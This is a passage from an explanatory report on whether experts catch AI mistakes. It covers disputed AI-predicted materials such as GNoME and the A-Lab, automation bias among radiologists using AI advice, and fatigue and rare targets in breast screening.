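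Success depended heavily on the recipe. Only 30% of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced their target. For 11 of the 17 compounds it failed to make, the reactions were too slow. Researchers made two more of the compounds by regrinding the failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. A chemist's prediction that a compound can be made may be confirmed in an afternoon, but a prediction that it can't may never be confirmed, because someone may yet find a better recipe.

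A compound can be stable and easy to make without being useful, because usefulness also depends on properties such as hardness, conductivity and price.

### GNoME and the question of novelty

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 were the most stable. Researchers elsewhere had by then independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, according to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*. That is about 0.2% of the most stable group, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

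Two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined part of the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once credible, novel and useful (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*). They read the first 250 entries of a smaller showcase list, then drew ten at random from the 384,870 stable structures and matched all ten to structures already in the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals.

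Most of the false novelty came from ignoring disorder, the random mixing of different elements over the same positions in a crystal. Terbium and samarium atoms, for instance, carry the same charge in a crystal and are almost the same size, so in a real furnace they would almost certainly mix this way. But the calculation assigns each atom in a small block a definite position, and it ignores entropy, which favours random mixing at high temperatures. GNoME therefore listed a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen with the two metals in separate, regular positions. With the metals mixed, it would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

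Artificial ordering also lowers a crystal's symmetry, so Cheetham and Seshadri could check the whole list for it without reading every entry. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which make up about 35% of it, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in the catalogue of real crystals lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1% of the structures.

With a sample of only ten, the true share of entries with known structures could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence, even if the two chemists judged all ten matches correctly. In that case, about 100,000 structures would be of new types. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, though they had not yet found one.

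Cheetham and Seshadri also raised objections that don't depend on sampling the list. It contains 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium, for example, yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these compounds make up about 11% of the list and are of little practical interest to most laboratories. The developers gave a few examples of crystals that conduct lithium ions and might be useful in batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri replied that the elements that let lithium move easily through these crystals also tend to make them break down electrochemically.

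In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, DeepMind said that it stood by all its claims and that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. It also said that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design. This is a fair answer on credibility but a weaker one on novelty, and successful synthesis doesn't show that a compound is useful. The critics had also found most of the overall compositions believable. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, was harsher, pointing to a prediction of H₂O₁₁ that he said most high school students could tell was wrong.

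Cheetham also told 404 Media that nobody has enough time to go through 2.2 million possibilities. At ten minutes an entry, one chemist would need about 32 working years to review even the stable list.

### How chemists re-read the A-Lab's results

The A-Lab was supposed to relieve this bottleneck by making the candidates automatically. Its builders reported in the original version of their paper that it made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days, and later made two more with human help.

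To identify a product, the A-Lab shone X-rays at the powder and recorded the angles at which they scattered. Each crystal structure produces its own pattern of peaks, although some patterns are nearly identical. Software then adjusted a model of the crystals thought to be in the powder until the calculated pattern matched the measured one, a process called Rietveld refinement.

Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others redid this analysis in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They recovered the measurements from the published graphs, fitted them with the same software, and checked whether known compounds could explain each pattern. They found at least one of the following problems in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab had classed as full successes.

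| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very badly | 18 |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, and chemists already know a disordered version | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

One example is a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, which formed only after the researchers reground and reheated the robots' failed sample by hand. The product was probably an ordinary mixed oxide that chemists have studied for years. The predicted structure has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees in the diffraction pattern, but the measured pattern has no such peak. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also points to an ordinary mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in pure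 magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and it changes steadily as the two mix. The product measured 4.203, which corresponds to about 74% magnesium, close to the 75% in the recipe.

In other cases, X-rays could hardly have distinguished an ordered product from a disordered one. Five of the products were lead antimony oxides related to the pigment Naples yellow. One of these contains tin, which scatters X-rays so much like antimony that the two versions give almost the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

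They also criticised the automated check for looking for evidence that the target was present without properly ruling out known alternatives. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World (2024) that the AI did not recognise that one element can substitute for another at random, and so took each change in composition for a new compound. The predictions and the check both overlooked this disorder, so the check could not catch the resulting mistakes, but a crystallographer who knows about disorder can.

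Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. A formal correction followed in 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They then re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the table.)

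Much of the gap between 36 successes and none exists because the two groups asked different questions. The A-Lab team counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered. By that standard the magnesium nickel oxide is a success, though it isn't a discovery. But the groups also disagree about the data. Leeman and colleagues considered half of the fits too poor to prove anything, while the A-Lab team reports that it could fit each of its 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target. Referees reviewed the A-Lab team's re-analysis, which gives it more weight than the original automated analysis.

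Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with properties that the user specifies, and its developers made one of its proposals, a tantalum chromium oxide, to show that it worked. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the product is essentially a compound first described in 1971 and included in MatterGen's training data. The two structures are drawn differently but match when one is rotated by 90 degrees. MatterGen had proposed the compound for its hardness, but the known version has a slightly higher bulk modulus (resistance to compression), at 181 gigapascals compared with 169 for MatterGen's version.

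Juelsholt concludes that a person must inspect every predicted compound to be sure that it is new, which would remove much of the speed that makes such systems attractive. Experts also don't fully agree on what "new" means, so two reviewers could agree on every fact about a crystal and still give different answers. No one had reported the exact proportions of tantalum and chromium in MatterGen's proposal before, but Juelsholt acknowledges that chemists dispute whether a new composition in a known series of mixtures counts as a new material.

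### Candidates for carbon capture

Researchers disagree about how useful metal-organic frameworks would be for removing carbon dioxide from the air. These are porous crystals made of metal atoms joined by carbon-based molecules. *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (Sriram, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports quantum calculations on thousands of these frameworks by researchers from Meta, Georgia Tech and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The calculations included water, which earlier screens had ignored. Air is humid, so a framework that binds water more strongly than carbon dioxide could fill up with water.

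*The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* classed a framework as promising if it bound carbon dioxide with an energy of more than 50 kilojoules per mole and more strongly than it bound water. Of 5,961 frameworks, 135 passed. Berend Smit of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne and two colleagues argue that the recommended structures are artefacts of the method (Jin, Garcia and Smit, 2025, *Correspondence on “The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery”*).

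This is plausible, though unproven, because the 135 are only 2.3% of the frameworks. If the calculation exaggerated how well carbon dioxide binds in one framework in 40, mistakes could fill the whole list. Docking has the same weakness at the top of its rankings, and a larger screen doesn't remove it. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (Sriram, Brabson and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to about 15,000 frameworks and nearly 60 million calculations. To settle the dispute, someone would have to make several of the disputed frameworks and measure how much carbon dioxide they take up from humid air.

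### Turning chemists' rules into filters

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of entries, but chemists can write down some of what they know and let software apply it. *Embedding human knowledge in material screening pipeline as filters* (Das, Ji and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to do this systematically, and distinguishes hard filters, which a real compound can hardly violate, from soft ones, which have known exceptions.

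Charge neutrality is a hard filter. The program tries every combination of the charges each element can carry and rejects the formula if none adds up to zero. Table salt passes because sodium carries +1 and chlorine −1. GNoME's list included TbSmF₃₀, which fails because the terbium and samarium could supply a charge of about +7 at most, while 30 fluoride ions would carry −30. H₂O₁₁ fails in the same way. The rule doesn't suit alloys, whose metal atoms share their electrons, so the program must first check whether it applies. The Hume-Rothery rules, which describe when metals will dissolve in one another, are a soft filter because several real compounds break them.

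Cheetham and Seshadri's method of spotting false novelty could also serve as a filter. One GNoME entry contains 16 atoms of terbium, one of holmium, three of erbium and 12 of iridium. The first three elements are rare-earth metals with very similar chemistry. Replacing them with a single symbol, Ln, gives Ln₂₀Ir₁₂, which simplifies to Ln₅Ir₃. Chemists have reported that structure for virtually every rare earth. A program could repeat this check for the whole list, so that people examine only the entries that match no known structure.

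A filter treats identical candidates the same way, unlike the drug chemists in the previous section. But it also repeats any error in its rule for every candidate. A cut-off at 0.01 electronvolts above the hull, like the one the A-Lab used to choose its targets, would exclude lanthanum manganese oxide. A filter that treated all the rare earths as interchangeable would discard any compound in which they actually occupy separate positions.

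Researchers can estimate a filter's sensitivity by running it on known compounds and counting how many it wrongly rejects. The estimate will probably be too favourable, because chemists used many of the filter's rules when they decided what to make. Specificity is harder to estimate, since it requires a collection of compounds that can't be made, and a synthesis may fail only because the recipe was bad.

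### Why the critiques don't measure accuracy

Critics of GNoME, the A-Lab and MatterGen found serious faults, but their critiques do not measure how accurately experts screen proposals. A critic who already suspects a list can search it for bad entries with no time limit. Leeman and colleagues needed a 29-page paper to cover 43 products. The critiques also do not show how many good candidates the same experts would have rejected, because no known good entries were mixed in to test for false alarms.

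Some experts also missed the problems in the A-Lab case. Its developers, who are specialists, published claims that passed review at *Nature* but that they later had to correct. Other specialists raised serious objections soon after publication. The case does not show how often experts miss or catch such errors.

Measuring how accurately chemists screen AI-proposed materials would require them to predict outcomes in advance, and a laboratory to attempt the compounds they rejected as well as those they accepted. The A-Lab's 57 targets could have served as a small test. Excluding four unclear results, 36 of the remaining 53 targets succeeded, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right 68% of the time. A chemist would have had to do better than that to add anything. With only 17 failures, any estimate of how often a chemist correctly predicts failure would have been imprecise.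 If a chemist had correctly predicted 70% of them, the margin of error on that figure would have been about 20 percentage points either way.

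## Do radiologists catch the AI's mistakes?

Radiologists correct some of the AI's mistakes, but even experienced radiologists often do worse on these cases than they would have done alone. Researchers can test this with old mammograms (breast X-rays) because biopsies and follow-up scans have already shown which women had cancer. They give the images to new readers, add AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how many of the mistakes the readers correct. Nobody has yet run this kind of test with materials chemists.

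### Planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean no sign of cancer, 3 is a grey area, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. They believed an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the suggestions were simulated. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table also includes each group's average experience, from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

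| Group | Average experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 1.2 for very experienced readers.

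The experiment can't show how many errors the AI caused, because it had no round without AI. A radiologist working alone would also have put some of those 12 mammograms in the wrong category.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a CT scan. They had no AI in the first round. In the other three, they saw an AI verdict of "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers had made this verdict wrong for 12 patients. Four of these patients had lung cancer but were labelled "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers unaided and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the AI, depending on how the researchers presented the verdict. The other eight had no cancer but were labelled "abnormal", and the rate of unnecessary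 referrals for them rose from 51.4% unaided to between 80.5% and 86.0% with the AI.

These percentages are imprecise. The researchers excluded one of the six radiologists, who had partly guessed the study's purpose, so the figures for missed cancers come from only 20 readings per round. But the same people read the same images each time, which makes the AI a much more likely cause of the differences between rounds than in the mammogram experiment. When the AI was right, the radiologists did better with it than without it.

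People may follow bad advice from a colleague as readily as from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found some extra scepticism towards AI in double reading, where a second radiologist reviews each mammogram after a first reader. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

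### Cancers that the AI does not mark

Planted errors may differ from those a real system makes. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used the actual mistakes of a commercial product made by Lunit. Ten readers from the British national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same mammograms with the AI, which outlined each suspicious region that scored 10 or more out of 100 and gave its score.

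Researchers at the University of Nottingham chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on almost half of them. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for this fall. If the researchers compared each reader's results with and without the AI, that is the lowest value their test can produce with ten readers, and it would mean that all ten did worse with the AI.

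On the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, however, the readers improved, and their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

A change in the readers' threshold could produce both results. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, distinguish two effects that people call automation bias. Readers may rely too heavily on the AI, which increases both missed cancers and false alarms, or they may move their threshold towards the AI's, which reduces one and increases the other. In their study, Swedish radiologists read 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without AI and then with a Lunit system. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%, as one would expect if the AI had made the readers stricter about what counts as suspicious.

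Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much of the Nottingham result this explains. On the 14 healthy women, the readers' false alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%, equivalent to raising the threshold by 0.53 standard deviations. The same change would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. Sensitivity fell to 39%, so the absence of a mark probably lowered it further. The calculation treats medians from 14 cases as exact and assumes that the false marks didn't make readers more suspicious.

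The AI's scores may explain how a false alarm could reassure a reader. On one healthy woman's mammogram, the AI marked three places, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something for recall when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues counted a Lunit result as positive only from a score of 40, because at that level the system's specificity matched an average screening radiologist's. A reader who was already worried about a shadow might therefore find a score of 35 reassuring. A mark also shows readers where to look, so an experienced reader can examine the spot and dismiss it, but readers get no such prompt when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked.

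The eye-tracking data fit this account only loosely. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it, although AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers instead. Correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so left tumours undetected.

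But these differences in gaze are tiny compared with a 32-point fall in sensitivity. In a 25-second reading, the readers made about 11 fixations instead of 12. The fixation rate also can't show whether a reader never looked at the tumour or looked at it and judged it harmless. This matters for any remedy, because requiring readers to search the whole image would help only those who never looked at the tumour.

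Readers don't always resist false alarms as well as the Nottingham group did. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without the AI. Experience seems to have protected readers less in the chest X-ray study, where false alarms rose sharply among radiologists with up to 14 years of practice. In that study the AI simply labeled X-rays "abnormal", which is harder to discount than a low score.

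### Do explanations help?

Radiologists might notice when an AI is wrong if they could see why it reached its conclusion. The usual way to show this is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the AI's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the most encouraging test of this idea, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan.

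Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms in three rounds at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with its recommendations, and finally with heatmaps as well. The researchers had moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one BI-RADS category without telling the radiologists. The advice appeared before the radiologist had decided in half of the altered readings and afterwards in the other half.

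When the wrong advice came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. Heatmaps lowered the rate from 41.7% to 20.0% for the least experienced pair and from 30.0% to about 17% for the most experienced pair. Without heatmaps, the gap between these two pairs was only seven readings (25 of 60 against 18 of 60).

The heatmaps may have helped less than these figures suggest. Radiologists always saw them in the last round, when they had already seen every mammogram twice and had more experience of the AI's mistakes. In the researchers' adjusted analysis, the odds of following wrong advice were 0.56 times their earlier level. From a starting rate of 36.1%, the rate would fall to about 24%, a reduction of a third instead of a half.

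The heatmaps may also have been unusually helpful because of how the researchers created the errors. They altered the AI's recommendation, but the heatmap presumably still came from its original analysis. A radiologist might see a bright patch over a lump next to a recommendation that understated the risk, and suspect a mistake. When an AI actually misreads an image, its recommendation and heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and may well agree.

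Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's advice gave radiologists little protection against its mistakes. When the advice came second, they abandoned a correct first impression for the AI's wrong answer in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), only four fewer than when the advice came first. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, still tells trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's and calls this "the cheapest available protection", but the experiment provides hardly any evidence that it works. Pesapane also warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

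Other experiments have found no benefit from heatmaps. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, recruited 92 radiologists to grade both breasts in 15 mammograms, with supposed AI suggestions that were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. They randomly assigned some radiologists to receive no explanation, a heatmap, or a heatmap and a chart of the features behind the suggestion. The three groups made about the same number of errors. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, so a failure to look at it doesn't explain the result. They looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

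Because the researchers assigned radiologists to groups at random, practice couldn't have produced a false benefit, as it might have in Milan. But they divided the 92 radiologists among seven groups, so they could have missed a modest effect. A senior radiologist, rather than an AI, had also drawn the heatmaps around the areas most likely to be abnormal, so they couldn't show what had misled a real AI. The researchers used the other four groups to test whether a video about AI's strengths, its weaknesses or both would change how radiologists used the advice. The videos made no clear difference either.

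Readers in the first mammogram experiment also had a heatmap, pictured in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, but their accuracy still dropped steeply. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap alone did not improve diagnosis, but accuracy rose by 2.8% when radiologists also saw how certain the AI was. The radiologists found these heatmaps unintuitive because the colours fell mainly around the edges of a tumour, while they were studying the tumour itself. Outside medicine, in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, heatmaps in a personnel selection task made people rely more on correct advice but did not protect them from wrong advice.

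In one round of the chest X-ray study, a box marked the suspicious region on images the AI called "abnormal". Images it called "normal" had no boxes, yet radiologists also missed fewer of the cancers in images wrongly called "normal" (20.7%, compared with 33.0% without the boxes round). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved readers effort on some images, which left them more attention for the others. But the round with boxes always came last, so practice could explain the result equally well.

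Explanations that make the reader compare alternatives look more promising. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found mixed results for heatmaps and more consistently positive results for methods that use examples. In one experiment the AI presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and in another it showed similar past cases. Both methods improved accuracy, but the experiments had only 10 and 16 participants.

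### How artificial the tests are

The AI was wrong on 30% of the test cases in Cologne, where the first mammogram experiment took place, and on 47% in Nottingham. A system in clinical use is wrong far less often, so these results can't be taken as the rate at which radiologists miss the AI's mistakes in a hospital. That rate could be higher or lower. Radiologists who notice frequent mistakes probably become warier, so they might check a more reliable AI even less. But they might also take more care with a real patient than with an old image in an experiment.

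Real consequences could make radiologists more deferential to the AI as well as more careful. Bernstein and colleagues told their readers in some rounds that the AI's verdict would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not. When no box marked the suspicious area, readers raised false alarms after a wrong verdict 86.0% of the time if they thought the verdict would be kept and 80.5% if they thought it would not. A doctor who overrules an AI on the record may fear having to defend that decision later, and an experiment can only weakly imitate that pressure.

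The fixed order of the readings matters less for the Nottingham result than for the heatmaps in Milan. Any memory of the mammograms after six weeks should have helped the readers find the cancers again. But they could have become stricter the second time for reasons unrelated to the AI, and only a group that read the images twice without AI could rule this out.

People also read differently when a collection contains many cancers. Without AI, the Swedish radiologists had a specificity of 67% on mammograms that had been read with 98% specificity in the original screening, where cancers were rare. An AI that makes readers more reluctant to flag a mammogram can prevent many false alarms in such a test, but there are far fewer to prevent in ordinary screening.

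Whether radiologists catch the AI's mistakes also depends on how obvious the cancer is. After seeing the AI's output, the Swedish first readers withdrew 64 of the 215 suspicions they had placed in category 3, but only one of the 75 in category 5. Studies that plant errors on clear-cut images may therefore overstate how well radiologists would catch the mistakes of a real AI, which presumably makes more of them on difficult images.

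The Swedish readers were often right to follow the AI. They withdrew their suspicion of cancer in 168 women, of whom 111 were healthy and 57 had cancer.

### When assistance helps anyway

Like the students in Skitka's flight simulator, radiologists can follow an AI's mistakes and still do better with it overall. If a is the share of cases on which the AI is right, R is the readers' accuracy on those cases and W is their accuracy on the cases where it is wrong, then

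accuracy with AI = a × R + (1 − a) × W.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues report all three numbers. Their AI was right 73% of the time, and the radiologists were correct in 78% of those cases and in 28% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The formula gives 0.73 × 78% + 0.27 × 28%, or about 64%, which matches the overall accuracy the study observed. When radiologists chose not to look at the suggestion, they were correct 61% of the time. If that was their unaided accuracy, the AI helps as long as it is right in more than 66% of cases. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise to 73%, even if they were still correct in only 78% of the cases it got right and caught only 28% of its mistakes.

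The 61% baseline may overstate radiologists' unaided accuracy on a typical case, because the cases they got right without consulting the AI mostly showed breasts that were clearly normal or clearly abnormal. R and W could also change as the AI improves, since people tend to check a reliable system less.

By the same numbers, the radiologists did worse than the AI alone, which was right 73% of the time. They rejected a good deal of correct advice, and when they disagreed with a suggestion they were wrong 70% of the time. In the Cologne experiment, the formula gives an accuracy of 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The AI was right on 70% of the mammograms, so only the very experienced group did as well as someone who copied every suggestion.

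Overall accuracy says little about screening, where almost every woman is healthy, so it's better to apply the formula to cancers alone. Suppose that readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers that the AI misses, as they did in Nottingham. To break even, they must gain enough on the cancers it finds:

required gain = 32 × (share the AI misses) ÷ (share the AI finds).

The AI missed 35% of the cancers in the Nottingham set, so to break even, readers would have needed to gain about 17 points on the cancers it found. If it had missed only 10%, a gain of 3.6 points would have been enough. Whether readers can gain that much depends on how many of the cancers found by the AI they would have missed on their own. An AI that marks only obvious tumours could have high sensitivity and still do more harm than good, because readers would have found those tumours without it.

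Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that, with the AI, the Swedish radiologists caught 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had previously found. This was a net loss of 23 cancers. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women, so they avoided about three false alarms for each additional cancer missed. That is a bad trade-off if a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall.

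Other studies have found that AI helps radiologists. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms with and without an approved AI system. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that the AI made them more accurate and directed more of their attention to suspicious areas. According to Pesapane, a week after the Nottingham paper, the same journal published a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. General radiologists probably overlook more of the cancers that an AI can find, so they have more to gain. The gains may well exceed the losses in ordinary screening, since Sánchez reports that AI support increased the number of cancers found in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women. But the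 women whose cancers the AI misses could be worse off than if their radiologist had worked alone.

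## Do tiredness and rare targets make experts miss more?

Rare targets make experts miss more, but long sessions seem to do much less harm than laboratory research suggests. The two effects are easy to confuse because screening usually combines rare targets with long sessions. A radiologist may read 200 mammograms without a break, and fewer than one in a hundred will show cancer.

### The vigilance decrement in the laboratory

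During the Second World War, British radar operators searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to stay alert, but they missed more signals as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly, according to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

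Psychologists still dispute what causes the decline. In 1963 one pair of researchers concluded that observers had raised their threshold for reporting a signal, while another pair found a fall in d′, a measure of the ability to tell signals from non-signals. *The vigilance decrement* discusses a third possibility, that people's attention sometimes lapses. Someone daydreaming reports neither real signals nor false ones, so lapses look much like a higher threshold combined with a lower d′ in the data.

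If the threshold is responsible, part of the vigilance decrement may be a prevalence effect. Observers may start out expecting too many signals, then become more reluctant to report one as they learn how rare signals are. National Academies Press also describes experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better in later tests, whether signals in those tests were common or rare.

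### The vigilance decrement in breast screening

Medline lists 608 studies on the vigilance decrement, but Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted only four studies before 2024 that examined people doing their real jobs. Two were about radar, one about airport baggage and one about mammograms.

In English breast screening, two readers check each woman's mammograms, normally in the same order, in batches of about 35 women. If readers tire, the women at the end of a batch get two tired readers. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016), Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested a remedy at 46 screening centres. For each batch, software chose at random whether the second reader would work in the same order as the first or in reverse. In reverse order, the last women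 the first reader checked would be the first for the second reader.

The trial included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. The readers detected cancer in 0.88% of the women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.02 percentage points lower with opposite orders to 0.04 points higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 0.05 points, or one extra cancer for every 2,000 women, so a benefit of that size is unlikely.

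This study didn't settle whether readers tire, because a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could easily see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that concealed it.

The 2024 analysis used the same records to study longer sessions. Many readers read several batches without a break, so the researchers counted how many women's mammograms each reader had examined since their last break of at least 20 minutes. Half of all readings took 36 seconds or less. At that pace, 200 cases take two hours, as long as Mackworth's test. The records covered 1,069,566 women. Screening detected 8,761 cancers, and three years of follow-up revealed 2,046 that it had not detected.

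| Position since the last break | Women recalled for further tests | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| First cases | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

As readers worked through a batch, they became faster and recalled fewer women, but the proportion of cancers they detected did not change significantly, so the drop in recalls was mostly a drop in false alarms. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would be 28,400 women. The same pattern appeared whichever end of the batch a reader started from, so it can't simply be due to easier cases at the end.

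Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant change in cancer detection in their English study, but their results are consistent with a small loss. Their model estimates that the odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 with every five further cases, which compounds to a fall of about 4% over 100 cases, with a confidence interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. They contrast this result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which cancer detection fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. But the English recall rate fell by 21% over the same number of cases, so the two studies agree closely. The main difference is that the Norwegian fall in detection was statistically significant.

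In both countries, readers seem to become stricter about what counts as suspicious. Per 1,000 women, the Norwegian readers detected 0.2 fewer cancers and raised 10 fewer false alarms, or 50 fewer false alarms for each additional cancer missed. That is better overall only if missing a cancer is less than 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

The English readers' recall rate began each working day at about 5% and fell to 3.5% by the 200th case. A break during the day brought it partway back up. Learning how rare cancer is can't easily explain why the readers became stricter, because each must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and so already knows that it is rare. The researchers say the psychological mechanism needs further study.

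Unlike Mackworth's observers, the English readers could also set their own pace and stop when they chose, so the late cases in long sessions were read by people who felt able to continue. The result may therefore not apply where a machine or a manager sets the pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study in which 22 airport baggage screeners showed little sign of a vigilance decrement at low and medium workloads but developed one when the workload was high.

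Time since the last break also measures only one kind of tiredness. The trial did not record how long readers worked each week or how tired they felt, so it can't show how well someone reads after a bad night's sleep. Still, the evidence gives little support for compulsory short breaks in mammography, and the researchers recommend letting readers choose the length of their own sessions, up to 200 women at a time.

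### The same cancers in the clinic and in the laboratory

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that non-experts missed a much larger share of targets when 1% of images contained a target than when half did, even though they could look at each image for as long as they liked. According to Caruso and colleagues, making targets rarer has by itself raised miss rates from about 10% to 30% or 40% in later experiments.

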